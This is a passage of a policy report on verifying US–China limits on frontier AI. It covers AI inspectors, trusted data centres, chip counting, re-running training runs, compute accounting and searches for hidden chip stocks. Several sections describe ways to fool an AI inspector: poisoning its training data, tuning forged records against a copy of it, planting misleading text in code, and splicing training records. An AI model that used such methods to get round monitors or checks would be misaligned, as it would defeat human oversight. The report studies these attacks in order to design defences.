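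Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of states involved. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred would need thousands of pairings. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The count is limited evidence about AI because it includes only arrangements that states accepted, not those they refused, and a few American–Soviet treaties probably supply many of the 61. Still, if the first serious limit on frontier AI is a deal between Washington and Beijing, precedent suggests that each will want to send its own inspectors.

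An AI inspector reports like a neutral inspector, because both governments approve its program in advance and receive the same verdict. Its origin is more like that of a party's inspector, because its engineers and training data came from particular governments or companies. A neutral official at The Hague also has a nationality, but her colleagues can watch her work for years and her career depends on her reputation for fairness. Judging a model's loyalty instead requires testing it or examining how its makers trained it.

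An inspected state might accept an AI inspector that openly belongs to a rival government, provided the state controls how the machine is sealed and has some protection against a dishonest verdict. A human inspector working for the rival could report everything she remembered, whereas an equally partisan AI could be sealed so that only its verdict leaves the site.

Neutral bodies would also struggle to hire people for this work. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector could do much of the reading for a small staff, but the staff would still need enough skill to notice when it went wrong.

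### What the proposed remedies would leave unsolved

The two countries could build the inspector together. Their engineers would agree on the training data, write the code and keep copies of both, so that either side could examine how each version was made. This is the best way to address distrust over who trained the inspector. But a saboteur could still compromise it by slipping a small number of poisoned examples past the reviewers. The country with the better engineers would also be teaching its rival, unless the two countries used an older model, which would be worse at catching clever violations.

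Joint construction also creates a new weakness, because the inspected state has a perfect copy of its inspector. It can forge records and test them on the copy in private, adjusting them until the copy classifies them as compliant. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping the machinery open and the tests secret. Each verifying state would bring its own tests to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The inspected state would then need some proof that the secret tests aren't a way of stealing data. The paper calls for research on techniques that would provide this, and accepts that they may never be perfect. The parties would also have to agree on where to put the data centre, because a host government could seize it if the agreement collapsed.

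Another possibility is for each side to supply its own AI inspector, with both reading the same records in the same sealed room. Each government trusts its own inspector, so neither has to examine how the other's was trained. The problem is what to do when the inspectors disagree. If both must report a violation before it counts, the inspected state can send an inspector that always reports compliance. If one report is enough, the verifying state can send an inspector that reports a violation whenever its government wants a crisis.

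The rule for combining two AI inspectors' verdicts matters less when both inspectors are honest. Suppose each catches 90% of violations and makes false accusations 1% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to report a violation catches 81% of violations with almost no false alarms, while accepting a report from either catches 99% with about 2% false alarms. A sensible rule might treat agreement as final and send disagreements to human experts. However, a state could then overwhelm the experts by causing many disagreements, and the experts would have to see the records that the AI inspectors were supposed to keep confidential.

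Some engineers propose doing without chips that both sides trust. In one draft design, each state uses only its own computers, and optical fibre links the two sides. A passive glass splitter copies the signals entering and leaving the data centre, and the verifying state's computer inside the building records a fingerprint of each one. The inspected state sees every message this computer sends home, so it can confirm that only fingerprints leave. When the verifying state picks a record to audit, both sides' computers rerun the calculation behind it in a sealed room.

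The splitter has no electronics, so nobody can use it as a remote switch, which was the fear behind the H20 affair. But it also can't stop a forbidden run. Both sides have to inspect the building closely enough to be sure that no cable bypasses the splitter, and to guard a rival's computer that receives a copy of all outgoing data. The engineers designed the scheme for models that are already answering users. Training is harder to audit because thousands of chips exchange data continuously, and checking one stretch of a run might require much of the data centre to repeat it.

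The easiest remedy is to keep AI data centres away from military equipment, which a government can start doing without anyone else's agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends this as a way to make later inspection less threatening, and silos had roughly the same effect for missiles. However, it doesn't protect commercial secrets. It also doesn't separate civilian from military use, because an army can query a model in a civilian data centre from anywhere.

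Armed forces will also want computers that no foreigner sees. Suppose a country with two million H100-equivalents exempts 5% of them for military work. Those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about nine years, so a small exemption might be tolerable, but a large one would defeat the limit. The other side must therefore be able to confirm how many chips the exempt sites hold. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests studying data centres built into containers, which both states would inspect and fit with monitors before the owner moved them to a secret location. The monitors would then have to send back their readings without revealing where they are.

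## Building and installing the inspection system in time

No AI inspector is ready for governments to install. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists AI inspectors among four promising verification technologies and finds that none of them is mature. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls that estimate optimistic.

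An AI inspector needs a secure place to run that both states trust, and software, including the AI model itself, that both have approved. It also needs a chip register, devices that record what the chips do, trained staff, and a law in each country that permits all this. Researchers have published estimates for the technical parts but very little on the staff and the law.

### How long each part would take

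The most detailed estimates are in Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 feasibility tables. Each figure covers both designing a measure and putting it in place.

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of who owns which AI chips, and where | Under 1 year |
| Counting the chips at a site | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what passes through a site's gates | Under 2 years |
| Human inspectors reading a developer's code | 1–2 years |
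| Sensors for the chips' power use and network traffic | 1–3 years |
| Re-running samples of the declared work to check the records | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| Secure add-on hardware fitted to the chips | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these numbers. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so these are estimates of how fast a determined government could go once it started.

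They rate each of the last three measures in the table as needing some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. If each measure took the full 200 person-years, today's field of 50 people would need four years to finish one and twelve to finish all three. Money would bring in more people, but training someone to defend a chip against a foreign intelligence service takes time.

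Other estimates differ mostly because they describe different systems. Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), but Plan A does not depend on a sealed AI inspector.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, is much more cautious. It concludes that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and treaties that cover military and intelligence uses of AI. Verification would require building special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

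At the other extreme, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls for installation in weeks or months, using parts that factories already make. This timeline is a requirement for a design that is still a working draft. A sealed AI inspector belongs with the slower estimates because it needs the jointly trusted data centre, which has the longest range in the table.

### What has changed since the estimates

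In 2024, Scher and Thiergart mentioned that AI systems might one day help inspectors review code. IFP now reports that Anthropic's models are significantly better than people at speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time. Models that can follow frontier code therefore exist, but spotting code that a state has carefully disguised is harder.

The growing number of AI chips makes it harder to build and install the system in time. Scher and Thiergart thought the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years. By late 2025 Google alone had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Newer chips each count as several H100s, so the number of devices to fit is smaller than that, but it grows with every month of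 delay.

According to the same essay, governments with a year's notice could securely remove the fast cables between server racks and limit each rack's data traffic. They could probably re-run outputs too, but reliably erasing a rack's memory may be impractical. No prototype had reached the accuracy the essay considers necessary. In re-running, for instance, about 1% of a server's output could differ from the expected result without looking suspicious, and the essay's target is below 0.01%. A later addition to the essay predicts that developers will demonstrate some of the stricter measures within a few months.

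Two companies have started building verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which copies the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia AI chips and re-runs the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the clearest case of public money already being spent on verification, although Amodo does not name the government.

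Both companies hope to supply the technology, so the failures the red team publishes will be more informative than either company's description of its progress. Both projects are also small. A rack holds about 100 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 100,000 would have about a thousand racks. Neither project involves a foreign government trying to cheat or an AI inspector issuing verdicts.

### What it would cost

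Cost looks like the smallest obstacle. Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and thinks monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre (interview recorded in July, reported in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). The draft design's target is a cost below 10% of that of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%.

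The draft treaty's figure for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 a chip, so a cluster of 100,000 costs about $3.1 billion. Monitoring would cost $31 million at 1% of the cluster's cost and $310 million at 10%.

The research is cheaper still. IFP says that a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It also cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that a data centre secure enough to protect a model from theft by a foreign state would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. A data centre for an AI inspector would also have to be secure against its owner, so it would probably cost at least that much.

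### The law and the staff

The Chip Security Act, a location-tracking bill, was introduced in May 2025. In or after August 2026, at least fifteen months later, IFP was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill would require much less of American companies than admitting a foreign inspector would.

A bill to register and inspect chips at home would meet more resistance. Critics of Plan A have already called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon", as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* recounts. China's regulators can act faster, as they showed when they ordered foreign chips out of state-funded data centres, but the system cannot start until both countries are ready.

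The number of inspectors needed depends on how much of the work AI can do. The United States kept thirty inspectors at one Soviet missile plant under the INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Putting thirty inspectors at each would take 15,000 people, and covering only the hundred most important sites would take 3,000. Most of the work is guarding, counting and watching, which governments can teach in months. Far fewer people could tell whether a rival has corrupted the AI inspector.

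### Two Cold War timetables

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It came into force in June 1988, and inspectors were at work in July. By contrast, the scientists who designed the monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began meeting in Geneva in 1976, and the treaty did not open for signature until 1996.

INF inspectors looked for missiles whose dimensions the treaty listed, at sites both sides had declared. They needed training, measuring equipment and permission, and the United States set up an inspection agency in the six months before the treaty took effect. The one sophisticated machine at the missile plant, an X-ray scanner for railway cars, did not begin operating until 1990. The test-ban scientists, by contrast, had to design a worldwide network of instruments and agree on how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

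Technology does not account for all of the twenty years, though, because for much of that time governments were not negotiating a test ban. Formal negotiations began in 1994 and produced a treaty in under three years, partly because the scientists' long preparation had already given them a design that they had tried out in international exercises.

Counting chips resembles an INF inspection, because anyone with a list of serial numbers can do it. Using an AI inspector to decide whether an experiment belongs to a banned line of research is closer to the seismologists' problem, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on how the inspector distinguishes banned work from permitted work.

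The Cold War also offers a precedent for building such tools together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle how to check a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990.

### A fast case and a slow case

The timetable below starts when both governments give the order. The technical figures are the low and high ends of Scher and Thiergart's ranges. For the AI inspector's software, the timetable uses their estimate for human code inspectors. The times for passing laws and for the joint trial are guesses. The fast case also uses the draft treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring chips.

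| Part | Ready in the fast case | Ready in the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in both countries | Month 3 | Month 24 |
| Chip register | Month 7 | Month 36 |
| Monitoring devices at declared sites | Month 12 | Month 36 |
| AI inspector approved by both sides | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Month 12 | Month 72 |
| Joint trial, with red teams trying to cheat | Month 18 | Month 84 |

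In the slow case, the trusted data centre delays everything else, because the other parts would be ready three years before it. In the fast case, three parts all finish in month 12, so a delay to any of them delays the trial.

If the order came on 1 January 2027, the system would be ready in mid-2028 in the fast case and at the end of 2033 in the slow one. Kokotajlo's median estimate, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is that AI will do over 99% of that research by 2032, according to IFP. The system would therefore be ready six months before the earlier date in the fast case, but after both dates in the slow one. If the governments started a year later, it would not be ready by Kokotajlo's date even in the fast case.

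The sceptics are therefore right if nobody prepares until there is a deal. But the two governments could build the trusted data centre before they agree on any limit. If they started three years early, the slow case would shrink from 84 months to 48. Starting early on the approved AI model would save no time in the slow case, because the model does not hold up the other parts.

### Work that could start before a deal

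IFP wants the United States to set up a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists, because no organisation is now responsible for having verification tools ready if they are needed soon. The consortium would lend out test hardware, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre that intelligence agencies would try to fool. IFP also recommends research programmes at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and at the National Science Foundation. It cites as a precedent Project Vela, the American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, which began in 1959, four years before the first test-ban treaty.

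The most useful of these ideas is a competition between teams, which could include national AI institutes. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, run real AI work on it and make mock agreements with the others. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another had broken one. An AI inspector that reliably caught well-funded cheaters over several rounds would deserve far more confidence than one that had only passed its makers' tests. If teams kept cheating undetected, governments would find out before they relied on the system to enforce a treaty.

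These are recommendations, and most are American. Beijing would have little reason to trust a data centre that American agencies had designed and tested alone, particularly after the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips. IFP does suggest using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures.

The paper that Shih and colleagues published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026 covers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could research them jointly in a way both would trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Scholars from both countries can agree on this without official approval, but they cannot give each other access to a working data centre. A modern equivalent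 of the 1988 experiment, with each side attacking the same prototype at a site in the other's country, would need the involvement of both governments.

### Starting with people, seals and cameras

Some measures need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, with international inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to show that none leave. They also suggest a cruder version of the trusted data centre, which would strictly limit the data that can leave and use staff who have little contact with the outside world. This might be ready much sooner, but it would require more from the governments.

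These measures would suit a compute cap or a full pause, where inspectors mainly need to know how many chips a site holds and whether they are switched on. Within about a year, inspectors could also check that operators had removed the fast cables between racks. Removing them makes large training runs harder but still lets the site serve customers.

The same inspectors could not check a research ban or a speed limit on self-improving AI without reading the developers' code, which again raises the fear that inspections would expose their secrets. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. Counting chips and cutting cables could be ready in time, but those methods can enforce only the bluntest limits.

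A blunt limit could still allow time to develop a better one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that even a one-year slowdown might let governments develop sturdier security features for chips. But governments might abandon the limit before then because it costs too much. If chips last four years, switching off the $3.1 billion cluster for one year wastes about $775 million of their value, not counting lost revenue. That is 25 times the cost of monitoring the cluster, if monitoring costs 1% of the cluster's price.

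## Checking declared data centres and laboratories

Suppose two governments have agreed on a limit, admitted each other's inspectors and installed monitoring equipment. At a declared site, the inspectors count and seal the chips, record what the chips do, re-run a random sample of the recorded work, and read the developer's code, logs and research plans. AI inspectors are needed mainly for the reading, because instruments and conventional software can do most of the rest.

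### Counting and sealing

The data centre's owner gives inspectors a list of chip serial numbers. The inspectors compare it with the chips in the racks, put tamper-evident seals on the servers and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. Baker and colleagues would add a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors study a building's design and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, since chips running on either would not show up in the power readings.

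Inspectors can seal the network as well as the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to train a large model across groups. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code.

An AI inspector adds little to counting chips beyond watching camera footage. The count matters because it sets how many chip-hours the owner must later account for. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

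### Recording the work, and evidence the owner does not control

The owner's computers log each job, including its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. Cryptographic fingerprints show that nobody has edited a record since the owner made it, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors therefore need evidence from other sources, such as Baker and colleagues' six layers.

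| Layer | What it adds at a declared site | Readiness, as Baker and colleagues judged it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed certificates of what each chip computed | Not ready. Current versions are probably hackable |
| Taps on the network | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Not ready. Nobody knows how to confirm a whole job from the samples, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
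| Sensors, such as power meters | An outside estimate of how hard the chips worked | Not ready. Sensors could go on existing chips, but converting readings into operations is unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Nearly ready. Weak against a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Nearly ready. Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Information the owner did not choose to give | In use already. Effectiveness unclear |

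To check their analysis, Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, asking them to point out errors or answer narrow technical questions. One hardware specialist said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a component built only to guard secrets, that they had got hold of. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. New software may not fix flaws in the chips themselves, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

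The three layers that depend on people work best when a violation involves many of them. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If only ten people know, it is about 10%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner regularly send many employees to an office the verifying state controls, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing, and these layers will weaken.

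### Re-running a sample

To check the training between two consecutive snapshots, inspectors load the earlier snapshot, the code and the data into a data centre that both sides trust, repeat the training, and see whether the result is close to the later snapshot. If the chips were serving users, inspectors re-run some of the users' prompts instead. Conventional software can do both checks.

Suppose the owner ran a forbidden training job and hid it by falsifying the records for 300 segments. After the owner has committed to the records, the inspectors choose 1% of all segments at random and re-run them. The chance that they miss all 300 false segments is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of re-running at least one. If re-running work takes as much computing as doing it the first time, the inspectors need a trusted data centre of about 1,000 chips to keep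 up with a site of 100,000.

Short violations are harder to catch. If the false records cover only 30 segments, a 1% sample has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and inspectors would have to re-run about 9.5% of the work to get back to 95%. These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%.

An owner can get a false record past a verifier in several ways. They could join records from two different training runs and present them as one. Almost every segment would then reproduce perfectly, so a random sample would probably miss the false join. Baker and colleagues suggest running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The owner could also submit "training" code that ignores the data's content and loads an answer hidden in it. To make this harder,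 the parties could require the starting weights and the order of the data to be random in a way both sides can confirm, and check whether the model remembers the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only in a limited way. The defences also work poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data as it goes, and nobody can shuffle that data in advance.

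An AI inspector can help at this step by reading the sampled code and spotting tricks like the hidden answer. The parties can make this easier by requiring all training code to follow a standard structure, with separate parts for measuring the model's error, calculating the adjustment and applying it. There would then be little room to hide anything in most of the code, and the inspector could concentrate on the rest.

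### Accounting for the chip-hours

Inspectors can re-run recorded jobs to test whether the work is real, but this can't reveal work that nobody recorded. They look for unrecorded work by adding up the chip-hours the recorded jobs needed and comparing the sum with the total available.

Suppose they can explain 97% of the month's 72 million chip-hours. At 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the remaining 3% could supply

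0.03 × 100,000 × 3.5 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This much compute is enough for two forbidden training runs and most of a third under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it is less than 3% of one run, and the owner would have to divert the same share for about three years to reach the cap.

Unexplained hours also add up over time. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP at this site, inspectors have to explain all but 1.1% of the hours over one month, or all but 0.09% over a year. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they could leave 9% unexplained over a year. A lower cap gives more warning time, as the section on thresholds showed, but lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 requires the accounts to be about a hundred times more accurate. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach for company logs would be small enough for the 10^26 cap but far too large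 for the 10^24 cap.

Even 3% may be hard to achieve because inspectors don't know how fast the chips worked. Baker and colleagues put the share of a chip's peak speed that AI jobs achieve at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose an owner reports a job that would take the whole site a month at 35% of peak speed, but has secretly improved its software to reach 40%. The job finishes with 12.5% of the month left over, enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work. The accounts would still cover every hour, and every record would still pass a re-run.

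Inspectors could assume that all jobs run at 40%, but then an honest owner who reaches only 35% can't explain 12.5% of their hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could help honest owners reach the assumed speed. An AI inspector that understood the code could also estimate how fast each job ought to run. Engineers at AI companies already try to work this out to save money. Power readings are a further check, since a faster program may draw power in a different pattern.

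An owner who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If re-running catches 95% of violations and accounting catches 60%, an owner who knows these rates will hide the work from the accounts, and the site's real detection rate will be about 60%.

### Reading code, logs and plans

Checking a compute cap mostly requires the steps described so far, but checking a research ban depends on reading the records of the work, because a banned experiment can be small, accurately recorded and fully accounted for.

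In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher proposes using AI to screen all the production and research code at high-risk laboratories, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. Programmers already use AI reviewers such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to find bugs and security holes, and engineers could adapt these tools to look for violations.

Suppose a laboratory registers a plan to improve a model that reads medical scans. The code contains an unfamiliar method of adjusting weights, and the log shows 40 experiments that vary this method and none that vary the medical data. Each document looks harmless alone, but a reader who compares all three would suspect that the laboratory is really studying how to train models more efficiently. A conventional program can search for known methods, but its designers have to anticipate every way a laboratory might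 hide its research. A human expert can notice the mismatch and order another test, and an AI inspector could do the same without taking secrets out of the laboratory. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI would be capable and reliable enough for this, so they designed their own technical checks to work without it.

Cheaper measures would support the AI inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI laboratories. Laboratories could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Scher expects these statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

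Reading the code of large training runs could also expose a covert team that uses its discovery on a declared cluster, because the laboratory would have to explain where the unapproved method came from.

Scher sees two difficulties. The first is confirming that the inspector reads the right code every time. Re-running can help, because a laboratory can't easily show inspectors one program and run another if the code they read must also reproduce the recorded result. The second is the quality of the inspector, which must be skilled, must not secretly work for one side, and must resist text planted in the code to mislead it.

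### How accurate AI reviewers are

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often an AI reviewer misses banned research that a developer has disguised. Researchers have tested how well AI systems judge research proposals, though, and the systems mostly did poorly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%.

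With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

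The figures for human agreement also matter for a research ban. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it was 68% when counting only strongly held views, and 77% when close calls were also excluded. If a ban depended on whether an experiment was important, two honest human inspectors would often disagree, and an AI inspector trained on their judgements would learn the same inconsistency. This is a good reason to write the ban as a list of approved methods.

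*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests a skill somewhat closer to inspection, picking out the bad items from a set. It labels machine-learning proposals as sound or unsound based on reviews for ICLR, a leading conference, and experts judged some of the proposals again. On the experts' labels, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Today's best models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to how they would perform. The size of the change matters more, because only the prompt was different. Whoever writes an AI inspector's instructions may therefore determine whether it mostly misses violations or mostly makes false accusations, and both governments would have to approve the wording.

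Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the newest, real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Wiggers (2026), in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, describes a new benchmark from the research institute Ai2 that tests whether models recognise new ideas. An inspector needs a similar ability to decide whether a method is already on the approved list.

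All of these tests are very different from an inspection. *TASTE* tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals is more promising. An inspector would check whether a method is on a list, which is usually easier, so a model that does poorly on *TASTE* could still be good at this. An inspection is harder in that a state might spend months disguising its code and trying it out on a copy of the inspector, whereas nobody wrote the proposals in these tests to deceive the reader. A commenter in a discussion of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion, but an inspector would have many more, since it could run the code, search the literature and ask for more records.

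A more relevant test would not need to be very large. If a red team planted 29 disguised violations among a laboratory's real records and the inspector caught all of them, the parties could be 95% confident that the inspector misses fewer than 10% of violations of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one clean record in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 clean records without a false alarm. The red team would have to keep inventing new disguises, though, because catching all the old ones is weak evidence that the inspector would catch new ones.

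### What a clean result proves

A clean result makes a hidden violation at a site less likely, and the reduction is larger when the detection rate is higher. Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is hiding a large training run. After a clean result, that chance falls to about 0.6% if the checks would catch such a run 95% of the time, but only to about 4% if they would catch it 60% of the time.

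The result applies only to violations large enough for the checks to catch. In the example, the inspectors could say that the site had probably not covered 300 segments with false records, and that unexplained work came to no more than about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They could not rule out small experiments, because the unexplained 3% equals 3,000 chips working full time, enough for 375 teams with eight chips each. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight chips. A clean result from the chip-hour accounts is therefore almost no evidence of compliance with a research ban. The inspectors would have to rely on what the AI inspector read, and it may not have recognised a banned idea or may never have seen it.

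Finding no violations at one site does not make a covert project elsewhere less likely. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying a research ban, especially if AI systems become good at AI research before the agreement starts. A covert project would then need chips but few human experts, so very few people could be interviewed or blow the whistle.

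## Searching for secret projects outside the declared sites

Through the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and reported no violation. They checked declared nuclear material in declared buildings. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites elsewhere unknown to the agency. An AI inspector would have the same limitation, since no state would give it the records of a covert project.

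Governments are the hardest violators to catch. A company hiding a data centre has to deceive customs officers, tax inspectors, the grid operator and the police, but a government can give all of them orders. It can also classify the site, jail anyone who talks about it and keep inspectors out by calling it a military base.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese armed forces published over three years, and finds that they are acquiring advanced American chips. Researchers could see this because the armed forces published the documents, which they could stop doing.

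### Ways to hide a project

A government that expects a treaty can move chips out of known data centres beforehand and record them as sold, lost or broken. Later it can buy more from smugglers or make them in an undeclared factory. It can keep the chips in one place, perhaps underground or on a base closed to inspectors, or spread them over many small sites linked by the internet.

A secret chip factory is probably the hardest of these to set up. MIRI notes that only two or three plants run the production process used for most AI chips, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could install cameras in those plants, count components at each stage and check that staff destroy the defective ones. China's own chip industry is the main complication, because its plants answer to a government that might want to cheat.

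Holding chips back is easier, since it exploits the period before anyone has a complete list.

### How many chips the count would miss

Plan A's team estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the method, most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would look for the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

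According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That concentration should make their share easier to account for. But if those five account for every chip, the missing 1.5% must all come from the remaining 29%, so investigators would have to find about 95% of the chips held by everyone else, including armed forces, smaller cloud companies and resellers.

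Public data is too imprecise for investigators to detect a 1.5% gap in total chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company reports and media coverage, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. Investigators would need the manufacturers' own records.

Chip smuggling into China is the best real test of chip tracing so far. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A.

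Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate partly on indictments and news reports. For example, one Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. The analysts also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They used a middle value of 25%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%.

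The comparison could overstate or understate how easy it would be to cheat. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, whereas under Plan A both governments would police the trade. But the smugglers were mostly traders working for profit, and a state preparing to break a treaty would have an intelligence service to help it.

Answering the objection that countries would cheat, a MIRI writer says nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.05% to 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025. Plan A's figure falls within this range, but the top of the range is 50 times the bottom.

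The count also has to stay accurate afterwards. Suppose owners report that 3% of the world's chips fail each year, and a tenth of those reports are false. The false reports would hide another 0.3% of chips a year, doubling the missing 1.5% in five years. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over failed chips.

### What the missing chips could train

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from July, citing Epoch AI, that the number of AI chips in data centres should double roughly every nine months. At that rate, the 20 million would have grown to about 47 million by early December 2026. The true figure may be higher, because newer chips each do more work. The missing 1.5% of 47 million would be about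 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The table shows how long hidden stocks of chips of different sizes would take to finish a training run, if all the chips in a stock were in one cluster and each did 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Source of the figure | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MIRI's low guess | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 500,000 | MIRI's high guess | 1.6 hours | 6.6 days |
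| 700,000 | 1.5% of the estimated current stock | 1.1 hours | 4.7 days |

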